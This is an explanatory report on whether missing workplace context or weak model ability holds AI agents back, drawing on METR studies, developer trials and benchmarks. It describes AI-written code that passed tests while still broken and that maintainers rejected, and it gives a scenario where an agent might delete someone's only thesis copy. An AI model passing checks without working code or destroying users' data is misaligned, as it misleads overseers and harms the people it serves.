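The developers disagreed about how hard it would be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel himself gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, also says the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts. Engram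 works on memory for AI models, however, so it has an interest in this being true.

Patel's evidence is mostly his own experience with a podcast and the models of 2025. He found that the models did not improve the way his editors did. But he never had a way to give the models everything his editors knew, so his experience can't show how much better they would have done with that knowledge.

### Weak agents

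Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, but replied that on most useful tasks models were held back by something other than an inability to learn on the job. Agents programming on their own could not match what a person does in three hours, and he thought this was typically because they were "bad agents" or "generally dumb/confused". An agent that loses its plan halfway through or misreads an error message will do so even if it has a perfect account of the firm.

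Greenblatt allowed that Patel's podcast tasks might be an exception. Even so, he thought simple further training on Patel's own examples would probably solve the problem, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He also took the lack of serious attempts at continual learning in ordinary products as a sign that developers had easier gains to make elsewhere.

Greenblatt also disagreed with Patel's claim that training cannot resemble human learning. He thinks people mostly learn a job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, does much the same. In his view, models are worse at it because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but both are differences of degree that are shrinking.

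The three-hour figure is now well out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This progress fits Greenblatt's view that there was a lot to gain in 2025 from making agents more competent, but it weakens his argument as a description of the present. If agents can now complete a day or more of programming and still can't edit Patel's videos, incompetence at tasks lasting a few hours is no longer a good explanation.

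Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Greenblatt points out that people usually count learning a job quickly as a form of intelligence, so a model that cannot do so is less intelligent in that respect. By this definition, what Patel calls a lack of context is a weakness in general competence. The distinction still matters when a firm decides how to respond, because it can collect documents but cannot make a model learn faster.

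Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast of rapid AI progress, agreed with Patel that continual learning mattered and expected it by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Patel was scornful of this idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finding it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. By November 2026 he had largely come round. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects models to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He has changed his mind about how long the problem will last, but he still says that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive and that they remain worse than people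 at almost everything.

Patel's two guests also disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives better than even odds to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil says about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

A reply to the December essay suggests that many copies of a model could learn together. Each copy might need a thousand times more experience than a person, but tens of thousands of them would be collecting it. This could work well for skills that many firms share, such as preparing accounts. It would help much less with tacit context, because copies working elsewhere would learn nothing about a payroll changeover that happened once at one company.

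### The context overhang

Samuel Albanie, a machine learning researcher, is more optimistic about what existing models could do with the right information. He was commenting on the paper of March 2025 in which METR introduced time horizons. METR had deliberately chosen low-context tasks, meaning those on which a newcomer does about as well as someone who knows the project. Albanie admired the paper and thought the choice was justified, but he expected the trend to mislead anyone who extended it to ordinary work. He made five claims:

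1. People gain a great deal from onboarding on high-context tasks. When METR gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and Albanie uses ten times as a rough figure.
2. Models read far faster than people, but agents do not get what new staff get, such as chat threads, emails, plans, priorities and transcripts of meetings. Albanie calls this unused information the "context overhang".
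3. Once agents have it, they will get at least most of the benefit that people get from onboarding.
4. Many of the long tasks that are worth money are high-context tasks.
5. A trend measured on low-context tasks will therefore be too cautious about longer tasks, if those tasks are to represent real work.

He predicted that time horizons would rise sharply at first and more smoothly later, because the most informative sources would come first and each one after that would help less. Agents might even surpass people, since nobody can read a hundred code libraries, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads before starting a job. He thought two things had held this back: firms keep such material in forms meant for people, and handing it over is a security risk. He expected the money at stake to overcome both.

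The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which has the least support. Albanie is right that there is no compelling reason why models could not use this material, but that leaves two gaps. First, his list consists of things that somebody recorded. That covers the first two steps of the scale, and some of the third where a firm transcribes its meetings, but the advice that the call-centre agents got from their colleagues was in no file. Second, a contractor who spends six months on a project reads a lot but also tries things and gets corrected, and nobody knows how much of the tenfold advantage comes from the reading. Albanie himself notes that METR's employees were probably better than average at such problems to begin with.

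His forecast has turned out well, though perhaps not for his reasons. In the paper he was commenting on, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, they would grow from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, and METR's latest figure is up to 27 hours. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough. But METR's tasks still have checkable answers and probably need little private information, so better models must account for most of the rise. An overhang would show up on other tasks, where an agent would do much better once it had ten years of a firm's chat threads.

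Albanie also grants that some limits lie in the models. In an earlier METR study, agents did best when researchers divided the time into several attempts and kept the best one. A person would normally do better with one long attempt. Extra documents would not have changed this difference.

*When Memories Get Good* makes a similar argument about continual learning. It argues that even if researchers never find a good way to update a model's weights as it works, long context windows, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could serve much the same purpose. If so, Patel's bottleneck would largely become Albanie's, and firms could start working on it now.

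### Deciding and taking responsibility

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main limit lies outside the model. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Somebody decides what to build, somebody builds it, and somebody checks and answers for the result. AI has compressed the building step, but the other two remain because they involve users' needs, the organisation's priorities and accountability. The people who do them also need to understand the code and the business deeply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think more capable models will remove these two steps.

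In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Estimates from earlier studies of how much of their time developers spent coding range from 9% to 61%. If coding takes a third of the week, a tool that makes it instant saves at most a third of the week.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn complex tasks separately in each one, and that privacy will limit what firms share. In a later note on Anthropic's use of its own models, Narayanan predicted that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. That sounds a lot like tacit context, but he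 welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep it through norms and law even after the technical obstacles have gone.

Even if the agent in the merger got every service date right, someone would still need to approve the list, because the dates may affect pensions and redundancy pay, and an employee whose date is wrong will want a person to complain to. Incentives can also keep context from the agent, since an administrator who expects it to replace her has little reason to mention the changeover.

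In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the idea that firms are merely slow to adopt AI, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and says that AI with human abilities would do the same. Patel adds that firms hire people constantly, even though it is hard to tell who is good and mistakes are costly. A model that could read all of a firm's chat and files in minutes, and had already proved itself elsewhere, should be much easier to hire.

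This is a good reply to anyone who blames timid managers, but a weaker one to the point about accountability. A new employee has a salary and a reputation to lose, which is part of why an employer can trust them, but they seldom get to approve pension dates in their first week. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly that happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a machine learning conference that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

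The GitHub figures don't show why releases lagged, so Greenblatt, Patel and Albanie could all cite them. People may have needed time to make decisions and check the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor think. Or the checking may have been slow because agents knew too little about each project and made mistakes, or because much of the code was bad.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate some of these explanations by varying the context and the model independently. Researchers run a weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks, with and without the relevant context, and keep the tools, time limit and marking fixed. The success rates below are invented.

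| | Without the context | With the context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Stronger model | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 15 points | 30 points | |

Context adds 30 points for the weaker model and 45 for the stronger. Switching to the stronger model adds 15 points without the context and 30 with it. Context makes the larger difference whichever model the firm uses, so it is the bottleneck on these tasks. If supplying the context and buying the stronger model cost the same, a firm with the weaker model and no context would do better to supply the context.

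The two improvements also reinforce each other. Together they raise success from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 percentage points. Context alone would have added 30 points and the stronger model alone 15. The other 15 appear only when the agent has both, presumably because the stronger model can do more with the context, so they can't be attributed to either factor alone. Splitting them evenly, which is only a convention, credits context with 37.5 points and the model with 22.5.

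Greenblatt's view implies that the weaker model will do badly even with the context, and that the stronger one will do much better. Albanie's implies a large gain from context on high-context tasks, even if the context is only text. If Patel is right, text will add little, and the big gain will come when a model can practise and keep what it learns. An experimenter therefore has to report what kind of context the agents got. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept almost any numbers in the table, since they doubt that success on tasks leads to finished work. A test of their view would have to vary who can approve the results and count what the firm delivers.

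If researchers give an agent only the sentence about the payroll changeover, they also tell it that payroll matters, and working out what matters is a large part of the work. A fairer experiment would put the sentence among the files that a new employee receives. The context also must not contain the answer, such as a list of correct service dates, because that would raise anyone's score.

The result also depends on how far apart the two models are. The 15 points might come from one new release or from two years of releases. Because models are improving so quickly, it may be more informative to ask how many months of progress would match what context adds today. In the invented table, the stronger model without context scores 35%, which is still below the weaker model with context.

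### When the answer changes

The results will vary by task. A mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the gain would come from a better model, while for the service dates almost all of it would come from context. An average over many tasks therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose, and most chose self-contained tasks because these are easy to mark. The balance should also shift toward context over time, because as models solve the self-contained problems, a growing share of what remains will be work like the merger.

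Some tasks have no single bottleneck. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time, and either a stronger model or added context alone leaves that rate unchanged, but the two together raise it to 80%. Someone who tried only the stronger model would wrongly conclude that the model was not a bottleneck, and someone who tried only adding context would make the same mistake about context.

The opposite can also happen, because a stronger model may infer what a weaker one must be told. In another invented case, context raises the weaker model from 20% to 70% but the stronger one only from 65% to 75%. The stronger model had already worked out the true start date by comparing the old payslip with the transfer letter, so telling it the date added little. In a trial of the weaker model alone, context would look like the bottleneck, but the stronger model's results would show that much of the weaker one's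 trouble was failing to infer the missing context.

It may be sensible for a firm to wait for the next release and leave its notes unwritten if a better model can work out what they would say. But if models and context reinforce each other, every new release makes the notes more valuable. Both can happen in one office. No model can infer the payroll changeover if nobody left a trace of it, but a better model will use the administrator's explanation more effectively once it has one.

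Even where context is the bottleneck, it may cost too much to be worth supplying. A developer spreads the cost of improving a model over all its customers, so a firm may get the better version for little or nothing extra. But the firm has to use its own employees' time to collect its context and keep it up to date. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this costs $60,000 and raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. A department with 1,000 cases a year would get 300 more of them right, at $200 each in the first year. A department with 20 cases would get six more right, at $10,000 each, and would do better to have someone who knows the answers handle them.

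## What does missing project context cost in software work?

The best measurements of how missing context affects work come from software, because programmers keep unusually good records. A project's repository stores its code and every past change, its developers describe each bug or planned feature in a written "issue", and automated tests check whether a change works. Researchers can therefore give the same job to people who know the project and people who don't, or time it with and without AI. METR has run most of these studies, but designed none of them to isolate the effect of context.

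### Insiders and outsiders

To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each test task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, and for all but the shortest they mostly relied on paid contractors. The contractors were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they came to each task as outsiders. Their times went into a formula for the probability *p* that a model succeeds at a task:

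*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the inner bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. The horizon therefore depends on whose work was timed. If those people had all worked five times as fast, every *t* and the same model's horizon would be a fifth as long.

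A project's own staff may well work that much faster, partly because they have context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. Their example is a maintainer, who looks after a project and decides which changes to accept. She remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. This definition is broader than tacit context because it includes knowledge of where things are in the code, which an agent can learn by reading it.

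The 170 tasks need little context. To see how much difference context makes, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's repositories. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six jobs in total. The researchers recorded how long contractors took on four of them.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | State of the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
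| Repair a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | Fit to merge |
| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | Needed changes first |
| Half of the two-part issue (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | Fit to merge |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | Fit to merge, with small faults |

"Merging" a change means accepting it into the project. The 5-to-18 ratio that Albanie reads as the value of onboarding comes from these results. It is based on only four attempts, three of them at jobs that take an insider five minutes. The longest job took a maintainer nearly four hours, and there is no contractor time to compare with that.

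The ratio also includes more than tacit context. The issue about reweighting runs was a single sentence, and a maintainer knew what its author wanted, while an outsider would have to ask. But contractors also had to find out what DVC was (a tool for managing data) and remind themselves how bootstrapping works, which they could have looked up in any manual.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same jobs to three models that are now long out of date: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success matched the contractors' times much better than it matched the maintainers' times. A job that took a maintainer five minutes should have been easy for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes at the time, but none of the models added the comments in about 30 attempts. That failure is less surprising given that the contractor took 93 minutes. However, the models and the contractors seem to have struggled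 for different reasons. The models already knew about DVC and bootstrapping, and had more trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

When several maintainers marked the same work, their scores correlated at about 0.9, but contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. This suggests that the maintainers shared an idea of what was good enough for their project, and that the contractors did not pick it up from the code.

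### A 27-hour horizon in an insider's time

Horizons have grown much longer since then. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, but models soon became too capable for that collection too, and METR came to consider measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure for public models comes from these tasks.

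These hours still measure how long the work would take an outsider. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an established professional's daily work.

The contractor ratio allows a rough conversion. If insiders are always 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours takes an insider between 27 ÷ 18 = 1.5 hours and 27 ÷ 5 = 5.4 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they take about 8 months to grow by a factor of 5 and about 15 months to grow by a factor of 18. By this estimate, models' horizon today, measured in insider hours, equals their horizon 8 to 15 months ago, measured in outsider hours.

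The ratio may well not hold for tasks this long. It comes from four jobs in one repository, and the 27-hour tasks are a different kind of work. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, so someone who had worked there for years might have little advantage on them. The conversion makes sense only for real project work, and it assumes that models do as well on project work as on METR's tasks when both would take an outsider the same time.

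The ratio may also shrink as tasks get longer. In the table, the contractors' extra time varies much less than the ratio, ranging from 64 to 93 minutes and averaging 80. We would expect this if outsiders mostly need a fixed amount of extra time at the start to read the code and learn the tools. If the difference were always 80 minutes, a job that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider nearly 26.

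Kwa and colleagues have a little more evidence for this. They timed contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made from real issues in open-source projects. The test's creators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four issues were estimated at under 15 minutes, a range Kwa and colleagues convert to a typical 3.9 minutes. The contractors averaged 33 minutes on these, about eight times as long. On the other two, estimated at one to four hours, or typically 120 minutes, they averaged 132 minutes, only 10% longer. But the comparison uses estimates rather than timings of real insiders, and the test includes only well-specified issues.

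Missing context must add more than a fixed amount of time to ordinary work, since a longer job gives an outsider more chances to go wrong without knowing it. The contractor on the reweighting job spent nearly two hours and still submitted work that needed changes. A job that takes an outsider 27 hours could therefore take an insider anywhere from an hour and a half to more than a working day, and only timings of insiders on long jobs would narrow that range.

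The 27-hour figure is uncertain. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the people who set those times disagree considerably, and a systematic error as large as their disagreement would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

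### Experienced developers with AI tools

Contractors and agents working alone both lack an insider's knowledge. An obvious remedy is to let the insider use the AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real issues they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

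The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. One is "implicit repository context": developers relied on undocumented knowledge of the code that the AI did not have. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts edits in the wrong place. Another knew what data would pass through the code and that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacked this context, and the developer found such things very hard to give it.

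This is a good example of tacit context. It belongs at step 3 of the five-step scale because the developer could explain it to a researcher in a sentence or two. The hard part was probably knowing beforehand which of many such facts the model would need. But the only evidence for this explanation is what developers said, and the researchers acknowledge that they often asked probing questions, which may have shaped the answers.

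Familiarity with the task is a related explanation, and the study has data on it. In the second half, developers rated how well they knew each type of task and whether they would need to look anything up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. This could be because the AI lacked what they knew. It could also be simply because an expert who can fix something in ten minutes has little to gain from any assistant, however well informed. AI often helped with unfamiliar tasks. One developer thought it had saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change), and it showed another a testing function in their own project that they had not known about.

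The remaining explanations are excessive optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. These causes overlap, since a suggestion may be unreliable because the model reasons badly or because it wasn't given the backwards compatibility requirements, and the developer rejects it either way. Becker and colleagues could not say how much of the 19% slowdown came from each cause, and they warned against relying on any single piece of this evidence.

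The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, so those who expected most from AI tended to stay away. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Others ran several agents at once while working on something else, and could not say how long any single task had taken.

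In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger, because the missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI helps most. It also thinks developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

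This also bears on missing context, though the update does not discuss it. The returning developers probably did not write down much more of what they knew about their projects between the two studies. If unwritten knowledge had been the main reason for the slowdown, better models should not have helped them much. The change therefore suggests that a good part of the original problem lay in the models and tools. This evidence is only suggestive, because newer agents can also read far more of a repository themselves, and the developers may have become better at telling agents what they need to know.

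METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design measures the gain from a better model fairly cleanly, but it removes project context, because participants haven't spent years maintaining the program they are given.

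### Code that passes its tests

An agent can write working code that a project still wouldn't accept. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared these two standards on 18 issues from two of the projects in the randomised trial. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and found none fit to merge as written.

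All four passing changes had inadequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar checks, and two had other weaknesses such as verbose or brittle code. In one, the main function was still wrong, and the tests had not caught the error. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a change acceptable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

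Little of this looks like missing tacit context, because the agent mostly seems to have ignored or failed to meet standards that it could have read. Both projects hold all their discussions in public and document their code thoroughly, and METR's staff read every issue and believed that none required private knowledge. They may have missed something, because outsiders can't easily notice that they lack a fact. But large open-source projects generally write down their rules on tests, documentation and formatting, and software can check the formatting automatically.

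METR's reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and four passing changes is a tiny sample. In March 2026 METR published a much larger review that addressed both problems. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they did not know which changes came from people and which came from models.

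The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

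The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. We can sort these reasons into plain errors and violations of unwritten conventions.

| Reason for rejection | What it covers | Error or unwritten convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change has bugs or does not solve the problem | Plain error, unless the issue left out what its author wanted |
| Breaks other code | The change damages something elsewhere in the project | Usually plain error, but sometimes only a maintainer knows that two parts depend on each other |
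| Code quality | The code is verbose, badly styled or departs from the project's standards | Mixed: verbosity is a fault anywhere, and a project's standards may or may not be in writing |

Problems caused by unwritten conventions should therefore appear mainly in the code quality category, but that category also includes faults unrelated to context. Comparing the models suggests that these faults make up much of the total. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality. All the models worked on the same issues with the same files and lacked the same information, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves, perhaps because some are better at inferring a project's style from the surrounding code.

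The human results suggest that we shouldn't expect too much from better records. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once merged. Standards may have risen, and the reviewers worked without their usual automatic checks. Still, maintainers often rated these changes as nearly ready, so some of the rejections probably reflect one person's taste. An agent cannot follow a convention that maintainers don't agree on, even if someone records it in an instruction file.

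The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer, revises the change and learns the project's habits in the process. METR therefore does not treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the review is also more than a year old.

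### How much of the gap is context?

None of these studies tested the same agent on the same job with and without the missing knowledge. In the randomised trial, that would have meant telling the model about the odd case of backwards compatibility and seeing whether it then kept the line. The contractors and maintainers differed in skill and knowledge of the tools as well as in context. The randomised trial varied whether developers could use AI, and the two reviews varied who judged the work.

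They do make it plausible that a newcomer can lose more than an hour on a five-minute job, and that some of that time goes to learning things only insiders know. For agents, the direct evidence that unwritten knowledge matters is the developers' testimony. The evidence that agents in 2025 had other problems is firmer. Kwa and colleagues describe agents that were told where to find the documentation for a programming interface, but guessed at its commands and opened it only after an error. Those agents first needed to get better at consulting the documentation they already had.

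The latest comparisons of test results with real work show a large gap but do not establish its cause. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures from inside two AI companies, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing context may be the cause, as with the smaller contractor ratio, but work inside a company is also messier and harder to check than a test task, and those differences could explain the gap instead.

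Hong (2026), at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried six current models on the organisation's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Similarly, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether a test is useful to METR depends partly on which tests it already has and what it is worried about, and a newcomer would not know all of that. It also depends on judgement about what makes a good test, which a newcomer may or may not have.

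## Can agents work out what no document states?

An agent does not need a written note if it can infer the missing fact from records the firm already keeps (step 2 on the five-step scale). Few researchers have tested whether agents can do this.

### What the usual tests leave out

Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models, to count how many go beyond self-contained tasks. They drew them from two public indices, papers that leading conferences had singled out, and the documents that five AI companies publish with new models. In 118, or 23%, the tasks include at least one organisational condition, such as scattered information, a need for approval or people with clashing interests. Only 81 report separately how well models cope with such a condition.

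Information is a source of difficulty in 66 of the benchmarks, but usually a mild one. In 25 of them, the agent has to reconcile conflicting sources among files it already has, which is as close as most benchmarks get to step 2. In another 16, it has to question a simulated user. Colleagues hold the missing information in only four. Tacit knowledge appears in two, though Barres and colleagues use that term only for knowledge that even its holder can't readily put into words. Even among 523 benchmarks they picked for looking organisational or being built on games, only 15 involve tacit knowledge in this sense.

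The share of benchmarks with some organisational condition has risen from 1 of the 49 published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 from 2026, although part of the increase comes from changes in what the indices track. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the benchmarks and had to support every label with a quotation from the paper. When it relabelled 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels matched. The labels are therefore consistent, but not necessarily correct, and a benchmark may contain a condition that its paper never describes. Mercor, where two of the authors work, also makes benchmarks, so it gains if the existing ones look incomplete.

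*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known test of professional work, includes none of these conditions. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts then compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which.

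GDPval's tasks are realistic in many ways, but Patwardhan and colleagues left out any that involve extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people, personal data or proprietary software. They also put the full context of each task in the prompt. This took a lot of work, since at least three people, and five on average, reviewed each task, and the writers revised it between reviews. A manager who sends a colleague a one-line request does none of this work. Epoch AI accordingly describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified tasks".

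*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines one GDPval task, in which the model acts as a federal grant manager and builds a tool for assessing applicants' risk. The graders judge only the tool. In an office, someone would also have to approve it, fit it into the review process and record its use, but none of this affects the score. Hua and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, because OpenAI never claimed to test those things. They also point out that when a benchmark supplies selected source files, its makers have already decided which evidence to use. In a firm with several conflicting records, making that decision may be most of the job.

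The best models now perform almost equally well on well-specified work of this kind. *All evaluations*, a set of leaderboards from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on the company's own version of GDPval with a rating of 1,866, followed by two models at 1,857 and 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues also shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem and detailed expectations about format. GPT-5 struggled to work these out for itself, and its work did worse with the expert graders.

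The omissions probably caused different kinds of trouble. An agent can find the data by reading the files, so failing to find it is mostly poor searching. Choosing the right approach mostly takes professional knowledge, which a model may have from its training. The expected format, however, may be one client's preference, which an agent can't deduce if the client has never expressed it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed all of these at once, so we can't tell from the lower scores which omission mattered. GPT-5 was also presumably judged against the work of experts who had the full brief, and it is now an old model.

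For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, wrote 205 scenarios in which a request looks simple but a good response has to respect constraints that the user never mentions. They involve concerns such as privacy, accessibility and the risk of a disaster, and the agent can discover them by exploring its simulated environment. To take an invented example, an agent asked to free some space on a laptop should notice that one large folder holds the only copy of somebody's thesis. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios in early 2026. Most people would respect constraints like these in any workplace, so the test probably measures general consideration and care more than knowledge of a particular firm.

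### A company made of records

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests step 2 more directly. It uses a program to generate a fictional company, then checks whether agents can answer questions about it. The company sells financial technology to other businesses and has 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls, 9,880 items of engineering work and 2,367 documents.

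An agent has read-only access to all these records through simulated versions of common business software, including Salesforce for customers and sales, Zendesk for support tickets, Gong for recorded calls and Jira for engineering work. The records come from a single underlying model of the company, so they agree with one another except where the program is designed to make them conflict. Code also computes the correct answer to each question, so the marking doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

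Some questions are fully specified: the question or a company document states every rule the agent needs. One such question is what percentage of customers in each size class have an open urgent support ticket. To answer it, the agent has to match 250 customers with 3,000 tickets, which is tedious but straightforward.

Gruenbaum and colleagues added eight questions that each depend on a hidden fact, one that no document in the company's file store states. The record that seems to hold the answer is misleading. The eight questions hide facts in three ways:

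- **A remark on a call.** In four questions, someone says something on a recorded call that changes the meaning of the records. For example, a salesperson has put down a lost sale to timing, but the customer says on a call that an outage was the reason.
- **Several similar records.** In three questions, two or more records all seem to answer the question, and the agent has to find out which one the company relies on.
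- **A method in an old report.** In one question, a report gives the results of a calculation without its rules. The agent has to recover the rules from the figures and apply them to today's records.

The program checks that the available records allow exactly one answer and that an agent reading only the obvious record will get it wrong.

### The service credit

In one of the eight questions, the agent has to find out what service credit a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its current contract. A service credit is a discount for poor service. The answer must give the percentage, the first month it applies, and the number of months from then until the contract ends.

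1. The obvious place to look is the contract record in Salesforce. The contract runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its service credit field contains a 0. An agent that stops here answers that Dovewood is owed nothing.
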